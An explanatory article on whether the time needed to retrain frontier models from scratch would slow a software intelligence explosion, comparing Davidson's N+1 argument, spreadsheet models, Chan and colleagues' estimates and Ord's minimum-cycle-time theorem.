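# Retraining time as a limit on how fast AI can improve AI through software

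## How a model generation is made and why retraining takes time

Retraining time is the time a developer needs to train a new AI model from scratch, starting with random numbers instead of an older model. For the largest models, it is currently about three months. It matters to the debate over whether AI systems could take over AI research and cause runaway progress, because a better training method doesn't improve AI systems until a developer has trained a model with it.

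In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) name two sources of AI progress, more computing power and better software. Computing power grows when developers spend more on chips or when the chips improve. Their definition of software covers nearly everything except the hardware: the model's design, the training algorithm, the data, the prompts, and the scaffolding (programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a long task).

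In a software feedback loop, AI systems improve AI software, and the improved AI then does more or better AI research, while the stock of chips stays the same. If the loop is strong enough to keep the pace of progress rising for a time without added hardware, it produces a software intelligence explosion. A loop that runs through hardware is slower because factories and data centres take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, contrast this delay with software, where developers can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately.

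That is true once the improved AI exists, but making it may take a training run. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the frictions that could slow the loop of AI improving AI, though they have no direct evidence of how much.

Automation could speed up research much more than it shortens training runs. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power OpenAI already uses to run its models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's. Even the low end is far more than the few thousand people that frontier companies employ, but extra researchers would not make the existing chips calculate faster. If a model generation takes nine months of research followed by a three-month training run, making the research ten times faster shortens the cycle from twelve months to 3.9, about a threefold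 gain. Even instantaneous research would give only a fourfold gain, unless the researchers also found a way to shorten the run.

### From an idea to a working model

A model generation starts with research. People, and increasingly AI systems, propose changes and test them on small models, because testing every idea at full size would be too expensive. Small experiments can be surprisingly informative. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one, and several changes may interact only in large models.

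The developer then settles on a training recipe and begins pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training follows, consisting mainly of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Once the developer has tested the model, the company's own researchers can start using it.

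*No Second Run* (2026), a report from the groups SII and Xinxu AI, follows one pretraining project through these stages in unusual detail. The team built six data pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages in total, which turned raw web pages, documents and code into 1,053 data subsets. It ran a pilot, stopped it after 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), revised the recipe, and ran a second pilot to 3 trillion before starting the main run of 11.8 trillion. The team completed all three runs within three months.

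The pilots seem to have improved the main run. After 1 trillion tokens of training, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.78 for the first pilot, 51.96 for the second and 56.83 for the main run. The team changed data and recipe together, so the gains can't be traced to any one fix. The steps come in order because some faults appeared only after a pilot had run for a while. In the second pilot, for example, two layers of the network developed a persistent imbalance that the overall average had hidden.

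Post-training also allows much more trial and error than pretraining. According to *No Second Run*, a post-training experiment can take as little as ten hours on one high-end chip, and a team can do tens or hundreds of them. A full pretraining run of the kind in the report uses hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, and most projects have enough computing power for only one. Post-training is therefore a natural place for an automated researcher to iterate quickly, but it has to start from a pretrained model.

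Only a few steps have to happen in order. Pretraining requires a recipe, post-training requires a pretrained model, the final tests require the finished system, and internal use comes after those tests. Much other work can overlap with these steps. Researchers can look for the next generation's methods during the current run. They can also try out post-training early. *No Second Run* describes lightly fine-tuning unfinished versions of a model to estimate how much post-training could improve it.

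The steps within a pretraining run also have to happen in order, because each step adjusts the numbers the previous one produced. Thousands of chips can share the work of one step, but step 500 can't begin until step 499 has finished.

### The arithmetic of a run

Four quantities fix the length of a run:

**run time = training FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The numerator is the total number of FLOPs the run requires. The denominator is the number of FLOPs the cluster performs per second, which is the number of chips times each chip's peak FLOPs per second times utilization, the share of that peak the run achieves. Utilization is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs.

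A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 72 days on 200,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilization. Together, the chips would perform 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run would last 6.25 million seconds.

Now hold the chips fixed, as the software feedback loop does. The number of chips and their peak speed drop out as things the developer can change, which leaves fewer FLOP or higher utilization. Raising utilization from 40% to 50% cuts the run to 58 days. Even perfect utilization would cut it only to 29, so this route can never yield more than a 2.5-fold gain from where the example starts. Reducing the FLOP has no such built-in ceiling, which is why so much of the argument is about efficiency. (A company could also move chips into the run from its other work, but those chips may be the ones running experiments and automated researchers.)

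Developers choose the cluster and the run together, so training runs that last months can differ greatly in scale. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, includes a scenario in which a developer trains a future system with 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is 200 times the arithmetic of the example above in a run only 28 days longer, and it would take about 29 million of the example's chips. The model in *No Second Run* uses roughly 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, its main run needed about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than one two-thousandth of the example's total, but the project still took three months.

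### What an efficiency gain buys

Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some level and this year's need half that, training efficiency has doubled.

Researchers measure gains in software efficiency by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improve. Eth and Davidson collect several such measurements. For image recognition, the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch estimated that efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months.

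These figures measure how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, so they can miss gains that let models do something new. Some gains also depend on scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. A twofold gain in a small experiment might therefore be worth more or less than twofold in the full-scale run.

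Training efficiency also differs from inference efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to run a model after training. Developers can often reduce this compute without training a new model.

Analysts put hardware and software on one scale using effective training compute, which is training FLOP multiplied by training efficiency relative to a reference date. If efficiency is 1 at the time of the 72-day run in the example and then doubles, a developer with the same hardware can either reach the same effective compute in 36 days or train for 72 days and reach twice as much.

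| | Training FLOP | Effective training compute | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 72 days |
| Gain spent on capability | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 72 days |
| Gain spent on speed | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 36 days |

If training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a more capable model in the same time, train an equally capable one in half the time, or split the gain between the two. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training runs last two months and efficiency rises 30-fold. The developer could then cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and still have ten times the effective training compute.

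The run takes half as long only if the cluster's utilization stays as high on the smaller job. Forethought's note similarly assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips at once, and warns that retraining could slow the loop much more if they can't.

Developers have usually preferred making models more capable to making them cheaper. Eth and Davidson regard GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a stronger successor, and observe that companies get much more excited about stronger models. But that preference formed when a finished model stayed close to the state of the art for a long time. If research sped up a great deal, a long training run would risk producing a model that was already out of date.

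### How long an idea waits

The length of a training run is different from the interval between releases. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that a typical frontier run took about three months and that frontier releases were one to two years apart. Research, preparation, post-training and testing take up much of the remaining time. The interval can also be shorter than a run, since a company can post-train one pretrained model several times and release each version.

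The delay that matters most for feedback is how long an idea waits before it is working inside a model, and neither number measures it. Engineers call this delay latency, and they call the rate at which finished items arrive throughput. Suppose a company does 72-day pretraining runs back to back and needs another 30 days for post-training and testing. A new model arrives every 72 days, but an idea that changes pretraining has to wait for the next run to start, then for the run to finish, and then for the final 30 days. That takes 102 days if the idea arrives just before a run begins, 174 if it just misses one, and 138 on average.

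Training several models at once doesn't help if the number of chips is fixed. If the cluster is split in half for two staggered runs, each run takes about 145 days. A new model still arrives every 72 days, but an idea now waits 211 days on average.

Not every idea has to wait this long. *No Second Run* reports that infrastructure and data problems were repaired while training continued. The delay depends on the kind of improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) puts it at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better pretraining, and seconds for better scaffolding.

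When an idea needs a new pretraining run, faster research leaves the finished model further behind the latest methods. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, methods improve by a factor of about 1.4 during a 72-day run, so the model is slightly dated when it is finished. If automated researchers made efficiency grow ten times as fast, methods would improve nearly 40-fold in that time.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same problem mathematically. It defines a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its return as greater research ability in a tested successor, and a number, R, for how strongly the loop reproduces a small gain after allowing for research getting harder. When R is above 1, gains grow from cycle to cycle. More research throughput makes them grow faster, but only up to a rate of ln(R)/τ. If R is 2 and τ is 138 days, the extra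 progress from feedback can double at most once every 138 days, however many researchers the company runs. The model is simplified, and Burtsev doesn't claim to forecast dates with it, but in practice too, past some point, a company can't make up for a long delay by producing more ideas per month.

There are three main views on how much this matters. Davidson argues in the Forethought note that retraining slows the loop only modestly in the typical case, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can reduce the time per cycle to zero, so a minimum cycle time would eventually cap the acceleration. The third view is that much of the loop can avoid pretraining, because better post-training, better scaffolding and cheaper inference improve existing models.

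## The view that retraining slows the loop without stopping it

Davidson thinks developers would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, enough that training keeps pace with research. Gains used this way don't make models more capable, so the loop accelerates more slowly. In Forethought's note, Davidson estimates that the acceleration takes about 20% longer in a typical case. In an extreme case, software has to double twice as many times before the pace of progress doubles.

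Davidson's note came out in March 2025 with the longer report, in which Eth and Davidson discuss two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion: retraining and the fixed supply of chips for experiments. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, and they put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and society doesn't intervene. Forethought labels the note as rough research and warns that it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions.

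### How fast the loop would accelerate without retraining

Retraining can only slow an acceleration that would otherwise happen, so the argument depends on a model of the loop without retraining. Eth and Davidson offer a simple one in which AIs write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes three papers, but two AIs finish those in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes 75% as long, and the times (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 months and so on) add up to eight months. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

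In the accelerating case, efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. Nobody in this debate thinks real software would do that. Real progress would run into some limit first, but the date is useful for comparing scenarios.

Chan and colleagues write the same idea as an equation that economists use for research in general:

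**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour speeds up progress. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but when it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

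Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

**dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)**

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and N doublings multiply it by 2^(N(λ−β)). The growth rate has doubled when that last exponent equals 1, so

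**N = 1/(λ−β)**

N is the number of software doublings needed before the pace of software progress itself doubles. A low N means fast acceleration. If β is larger than λ, the loop slows down instead. Solving the equation also gives the time until A becomes infinite, which is N divided by the initial growth rate.

Many discussions use the ratio r = λ/β instead of N. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly. If λ and β are both small, each doubling changes the growth rate only a little, even when r is high.

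Davidson uses an N of about 5 and thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. The figure comes from work he later published with Houlden as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They allow for the fixed number of chips by assuming that research needs both labour and experiments, which makes extra labour worth less. In place of λ they use 0.3, so doubling labour speeds up research by only 23%. With r at 2.5, β is 0.12. The difference between 0.3 and β is 0.18, which gives an N of 5.6, and they round this to 5.

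An r of 2.5 is close to their median among cases where progress accelerates, so "typical" here means typical of scenarios where an explosion is already under way. Their overall median is 1.2, and they give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. With an r of 1.2 and the same 0.3, N would be 20.

### Why retraining adds one doubling

With retraining, each pass through the loop has two steps. Researchers improve the software, and then developers train a model with it. To double the pace of the loop, they have to halve the time each step takes.

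If N is 5, five software doublings make the research step twice as fast. If developers use all five to build a more capable model, the new training run takes as much computing power as the old one and lasts just as long. So Forethought's note adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The pace of the loop now doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so N becomes N + 1.

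The result holds for any positive N. Suppose developers divide a total gain in training efficiency, F, into a gain in capability, A, and a gain in training speed, s, so that F = A × s. Research speeds up in proportion to A^(1/N). For training to keep up, s must also equal A^(1/N), so F = A^(1+1/N) and the pace of the loop rises in proportion to F^(1/(N+1)). If N is 5, a 64-fold gain in efficiency gives models with 32 times the effective training compute and training runs that take half as long.

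This explains why Davidson thinks retraining can't stop an acceleration that would otherwise happen. If N is a finite positive number, so is N + 1. The runs get shorter exactly as fast as research speeds up.

It also gives the size of the delay. The time to the model's endpoint is N divided by the initial growth rate, so replacing N with N + 1 makes it longer by a fraction of 1/N. That is 10% when N is 10, 20% when N is 5, 50% when N is 2, and 100% when N is 1. The delay is proportionally larger in a fast explosion because halving a training run always takes one doubling of efficiency, however quickly the loop accelerates, and that doubling is a larger share of those available.

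Eth and Davidson make a similar argument about the length of training runs. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. All the runs together would take at most 20 months, however many there were. If each run took 75% as long as the one before, the limit would be eight months. An unlimited number of model generations can therefore fit into a finite period if each run is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion.

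They are a little more cautious than Davidson is in the note, accepting that shortening every run might use up so much of the efficiency gain that progress no longer accelerates. The N + 1 calculation rules this out by assuming that developers can always exchange one doubling of efficiency for half the training time.

Davidson and Houlden put the extra doubling into a larger simulation and found that it hardly mattered. They drew random values for the initial speed-up from automating research, for r, and for how far software could improve before reaching fundamental limits. Including retraining changed the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year or less from 56% to 57%, and the chance of fitting in at least ten years of progress from 17% to 19%.

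Surprisingly, retraining makes rapid progress slightly more likely in the simulation. This is partly because Davidson and Houlden's rule also works in reverse. When progress slows down, developers can let runs get longer again and put the savings into capability, which makes the slowdown gentler. Davidson and Houlden had also already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial speed-up, so the simulation tests only whether retraining changes the acceleration after that point. It uses the same N + 1 rule as the note, so it can't confirm that the rule is right.

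### The spreadsheet models

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheets that show a much longer delay. In Forethought's note, he imagines a developer who has just trained an AI that can do all AI research. The training run used 10²⁹ FLOP and took 100 days. The developer can now use that computing power for something else.

In the version with retraining, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuously retraining the AI. Davidson adds up all the training the AI has ever had, weighting each FLOP by the efficiency of the methods used at the time. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to this total. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every better algorithm takes effect at once. He thinks this version suits better prompting, tool use and cheaper inference, and perhaps fine-tuning.

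Retraining slows things down here because new training has to outweigh 100 days of old training. In 60 days, half the cluster can do only 30% as much arithmetic as the original run. By day 60, methods have improved so much that each new FLOP counts for four of the original ones, but most of the new training took place before that, so the total has risen only from 1 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. By day 100 it is 2.5 × 10²⁹, and by day 200 it is 1.3 × 10³⁰. The better AI then finds improvements faster, and the curve turns sharply upwards. (Davidson's text gives a 100-fold gain by day 200, but the figures in his own table make it 13-fold. The note is as rough as its label warns.)

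The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in the spreadsheets. Davidson didn't report a result for a 30-day run with N at 2.

| N | Initial software doubling time, with research labour fixed (months) | Without retraining (months) | With retraining, 100-day first run (months) | With retraining, 30-day first run (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
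| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

When N is 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16 if the first run took 100 days, and to 10 if it took 30 days. Across the table, the explosion takes about three times as long with a 100-day first run and two to two and a half times as long with a 30-day one. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if the first fully automated AI researcher takes as long to train as today's models do. The bottom row is an exception, but it combines a very low N with software that doubles every two weeks from the start.

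Even these figures may understate the delay for a developer that has to start every model from scratch. In the spreadsheet, new training adds to what the AI has already learned. Ege Erdil, who with Matthew Barnett has argued that a software intelligence explosion wouldn't go very far, made a version in which each new model starts from nothing. Davidson links to it in the note but doesn't give its results.

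### Why one method gives 20% and the other gives threefold

Both methods use the same kind of growth model, and without retraining they give nearly the same result. With N at 3 and an initial doubling time of 1.2 months, the formula gives an endpoint of 5.2 months and the spreadsheet gives 5. Adding one to N raises the formula's endpoint to only 6.9 months, far from 16.

In the Forethought note, Davidson explains that the methods start with training runs of different lengths. In the spreadsheet, software already improves about ten times as fast as it does today, but the latest training run still took 100 days. In the N + 1 calculation, runs get shorter as research speeds up. By the time research is ten times as fast, a run that used to take 100 days would take about 10, so training would be a small part of the delay from the beginning.

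The smaller delay is more plausible if AI takes over the research gradually, because developers then have time and reason to shorten their training runs along the way. If AI takes over suddenly, developers start the explosion with runs that suit the old pace of research, and the delay is closer to the spreadsheet's. The results for a 30-day first run fall between the two, which fits this account.

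A developer surprised by sudden automation could eventually shorten its long training runs, though. Cutting a run from 100 days to 10 takes a tenfold gain in training efficiency, or 3.3 doublings. At 1.2 months per doubling, that is about four months of research. Adding this to the formula's 6.9 months gives an endpoint of roughly 11 months when N is 3. This rough estimate suggests that much of the gap is a one-time delay while the developer adjusts to the faster pace.

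Some of the gap may also come from how compute is divided. The developer who has to retrain puts only half the cluster into research, while the one who doesn't puts in all of it. If research ran at half speed throughout, the explosion would take twice as long even if training were instantaneous, and in most of the 30-day results it takes only about twice as long. But Davidson also writes that software would initially double in 35 days in both versions, with research labour fixed. That is hard to reconcile with one version having twice the compute for research, so it isn't clear how much of the threefold delay comes from waiting for training and how much from the compute that training uses.

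### The same rule with newer estimates

Chan and colleagues calculate how soon progress could become ten times as fast after full automation. This is a more useful endpoint than infinity because real progress might reach it. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so N is about 2.6. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency. They round up to nine doublings and get a total of about 17 months.

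Their calculation leaves out retraining. Applying Davidson's rule to the calculation, which they don't do, raises N from 2.6 to 3.6 and replaces λ−β with 1/3.6, or about 0.28.

| | Chan and colleagues | With one doubling added to N |
|---|---|---|
| N | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 82% |
| Doublings until the pace is tenfold | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| Months until the pace is tenfold | 17 | 23 |

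The total in the last column counts 12 doublings, rounded up in the same way. Retraining adds six months, or about a third. By then, efficiency has improved about 3,700-fold. Developers have used a tenfold gain to shorten training, so a run that took three months at the start would take nine days at the end. They have used the remaining 370-fold gain to improve the models.

The difference between 17 and 23 months is small compared with the uncertainty about λ and β. Two of the three 90% intervals for r in the underlying research include values below 1, where progress would slow and retraining would hardly matter. Chan and colleagues took their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), which also contains a reason to expect lower ones. If experiments account for about two-thirds of what goes into research and the number of chips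 is fixed, effective returns fall roughly threefold, to below 1. Chan and colleagues leave this out of their calculation for simplicity. It also helps explain why their N is so much lower than the 5 that Davidson uses.

### What the extra doubling takes for granted

The calculation assumes that research stops while a model trains. Davidson acknowledges in Forethought's note that the two would overlap in reality, which reduces how much a long training run slows progress.

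Within that simplified picture, Davidson's rule is close to the best a developer could do. Take a cycle with nine months of research and three months of training, and let N be 5. Halving both steps, as the rule prescribes, takes six doublings. If the developer never shortens the training run, halving the cycle means cutting research from nine months to three, which takes about eight. The combination that takes the fewest doublings, 5.8, is five months of research and one month of training. So even a developer who only cares about the next halving should shorten the training run.

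A more doubtful assumption is that each software doubling halves training time. Davidson and Houlden define a software doubling as any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI researcher. They think doubling training efficiency is more useful than that, because developers can use it to train a smarter model, and smarter researchers are more useful than extra ones. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure, while training efficiency has doubled every six.

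On those figures, one doubling of training efficiency is worth two software doublings. A developer who uses that efficiency doubling to halve a training run gives up both software doublings. N would then become N + 2, rising from 5 to 7 in the typical case and from 1 to 3 in the extreme case. The delay in the typical case would be 40% instead of 20%. Davidson and Houlden don't make this correction, and their two-to-one ratio is a rough guess. Even with the correction, retraining wouldn't stop the acceleration. The correction doesn't apply to the 23-month figure, because Chan and colleagues already use returns estimated from training efficiency.

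Some software improvements can't shorten a training run. More efficient inference lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and better scaffolding makes each of them more useful, but neither reduces the compute needed for pretraining. This is a limited problem for Davidson's case, because a developer needs only some of the gains to come from training efficiency, and the other gains don't require a new pretraining run. He leaves inference and post-training gains out of both spreadsheets and says they could allow a much faster explosion than his results suggest.

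The exchange also depends on Davidson's assumption that developers can spread a smaller training job across the whole cluster. This assumption matters more as the pace increases. A 100-day run has to shrink to 10 days for a tenfold pace, to one day for a hundredfold pace, and to no time at the endpoint in Davidson's table. Ord objects that some part of the cycle can't shrink like this, and the equation has no term for a minimum.

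Finally, the 20% figure depends on developers shortening their training runs before AI fully takes over research, and there is little sign of this so far. Chan and colleagues still put training runs at three months or more, citing a July 2025 estimate, even though they report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. This is weak evidence, because the estimate is over a year old and companies have had little reason to shorten runs while models stayed useful for many months. But if the first AI to automate all research comes out of a three-month run, the delay would probably start out closer to the one in Davidson's spreadsheet than to his headline figure.

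## The view that a minimum training time caps the acceleration

Davidson's rule lets developers keep shortening their training runs as long as research keeps speeding up. Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that this can go on forever. He proves that growth can't reach infinity by a finite date unless the time per cycle falls to zero fast enough. A minimum cycle time would therefore rule out the most extreme kind of explosion, but not very fast progress, and Ord doesn't claim otherwise.

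### What smooth equations leave out

Chan and colleagues borrow a continuous growth equation from economics, in which better software immediately adds to the research workforce and the larger workforce immediately improves the software. Real AI systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, uses it for a while and then replaces it. The company's methods may get much better between replacements, but the model doing the research stays the same.

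Treating steps as a smooth curve is often harmless. Ord gives the example of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip around the loop takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. The steps in AI research, by contrast, can last for months.

The equation from Chan and colleagues shows how much this can matter. With their values for λ and β, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, software quality reaches infinity after 19 months. Now suppose that each model does research for exactly three months, and a successor then takes over with every improvement found so far. Neither Ord nor Chan and colleagues make this comparison, but the same equation gives these results:

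| Months after full automation | Software gain, smooth equation | Software gain, new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 | 1,900-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | 107-fold |
| 36 | infinite since month 19 | 290,000-fold |

In the stepped version, the pace becomes ten times as fast after about 39 months instead of 17. This slightly understates the delay, because a training run can't use methods that researchers discover after it has started. So if developers never shortened a three-month cycle, the delay would be much longer than the six months that Davidson's extra doubling adds. Progress in this version is still fast, though. Software gets 290,000 times better in three years, and its improvement keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinitely fast.

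### The two conditions for infinite growth

Ord's model has three ingredients. Aₙ is the AI's capability after n trips around the feedback loop. Tₙ is the time the nth trip takes, which he calls the generation time, borrowing a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The total time elapsed after n trips is

**tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ**

Capability stays at Aₙ from time tₙ until the next cycle is complete, when it jumps to Aₙ₊₁. On a graph this looks like a staircase, where the width of each stair is the time the cycle took and the height is the capability it added.

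For the staircase to reach infinity by some finite date, it needs infinitely many stairs before that date, because a finite number of finite stairs always ends at a finite height. The stairs also have to add up to an unlimited height. If they get smaller too quickly, even infinitely many of them stay below some ceiling. Together these two conditions are enough, which gives Ord's theorem:

**Growth is singular if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite**

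Here ΔAₙ is the capability gained in cycle n, and Σ means the sum over all cycles. In words, the cycle times have to add up to a finite number and the capability gains to infinity.

Cycles can keep getting shorter without infinitely many of them fitting into a finite time. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total grows very slowly, but it has no limit. The third and fourth cycles together take more than half a year, and so do the next four, the next eight, and every later group that has twice as many cycles as the one before. Only a finite number of cycles can therefore finish before any given date.

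If the nth cycle takes 1/2ⁿ years instead, the cycles last six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Infinitely many of them take one year in total, so capability reaches infinity at the end of that year even if each cycle adds the same small amount.

Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop with cycle times of 1/n in which each cycle multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Even this growth is never singular. He then imagines a loop with cycle times of 1/n^1.01 in which the nth cycle adds only 1/n to capability. This growth is singular because the cycle times fall slightly faster, which makes their sum finite.

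The loop without a singularity can be the more dangerous one, though. If capability starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year, that loop reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The singular loop has reached about 3 by then, and its singularity arrives after about a century. The theorem separates growth that reaches infinity from growth that doesn't, which can be a poor guide to what happens in the years that matter.

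### Why a minimum rules out infinity

If every cycle takes at least a week, a year can contain at most 52 complete cycles. Each can add an enormous amount, but the total gain is still finite, and the same is true if the minimum is one day or one second. Ord also tries a continuous equation in which progress at any moment depends on the AI's capability a fixed time earlier. Growth in this equation can be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

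Eth and Davidson's example, where each run takes 90% as long as the one before, satisfies the theorem because the runs add up to 20 months. Ord accepts the mathematics and notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim developers could really make an endless series of such improvements. He questions how long the pattern can last, because he expects training times to reach a limit, after which the equations stop describing what happens.

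He doesn't measure that limit. He argues that every kind of improvement takes some time to make, and that the quickest loops, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffolding, cover too little of AI research to keep going on their own. This seems a reasonable argument that some minimum exists, but it doesn't establish whether the minimum is a month or an hour. That depends on how far developers can spread a training run over many chips.

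People usually describe progress by its doubling time, and that is misleading here. Ord defines the doubling time as the length of a cycle divided by the number of doublings in it:

**Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)**

Suppose every cycle takes three months, and successive cycles contain one, two, four and eight doublings. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days and keeps falling towards zero. Although this resembles the approach to a singularity, each cycle contains more doublings than the last and still takes three months.

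Rising growth rates can be misleading in the same way. Ord considers a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year and eventually outgrow any exponential, but it would never become infinite.

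### Solomonoff and Moravec

The idea that AI could shorten its own development cycle is about forty years old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years. If there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the workforce would be twice as large and the doubling time would fall to two years.

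Solomonoff described this with two equations:

**dc/dt = R·x**

**d(ln x)/dt = k·c**

The size of the computer science community, human and artificial, is c, which starts at 1 and grows as people buy machines. R is how much they spend, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. The constant k is 0.173, which gives the four-year doubling when c is 1. For any spending above zero, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If R is 1, which would be enough to match the whole human community in one year at the starting price, c reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

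His loop runs through hardware, and his equations include no cycle time. He assumes that better computers are on sale as soon as the community learns how to make them. In Ord's retelling, suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. AI researchers who run twice as fast then complete the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year, and the infinite series ends after four years. Ord doesn't think this would happen with real chips, because better ones take increasing amounts of labour and money to develop, and factories can't produce a new generation arbitrarily quickly.

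In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec studied how much speed-up such a loop needs. He assumed that computers do most of the research, so the growth rate of knowledge depends on their speed. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows only exponentially. If computing power rises with the square of knowledge, because each computer gets faster and there are more of them, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

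Ord's theorem gives a simple explanation. Suppose each new generation of machines takes the same amount of research. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, it needs 1/n as much time, and the total time over all generations is infinite. If it works n² times as fast, the total is only about 1.64 times the length of the first cycle.

In 1999 Moravec couldn't solve the cases in between, but in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) he found that if growth depends on any power of capability even slightly above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. He also found equations just below this threshold, such as dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), where x grows as an exponential of an exponential but never reaches infinity.

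Smooth equations allow only a very narrow range of cases where growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, and the form economists usually use allows none. This is why people often assume that anything faster than exponential must end in a singularity. Ord finds that these cases become the normal result when the loop runs in discrete steps. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever the gain per cycle rises faster than capability does, but it reaches a singularity only if the length of the cycles also shrinks to zero.

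### The phases of an explosion with a minimum cycle time

Once cycles can't get any shorter, capability grows linearly if each cycle adds the same amount, and exponentially if each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord considers the exponential case quite plausible, and on that basis describes an explosion in four phases.

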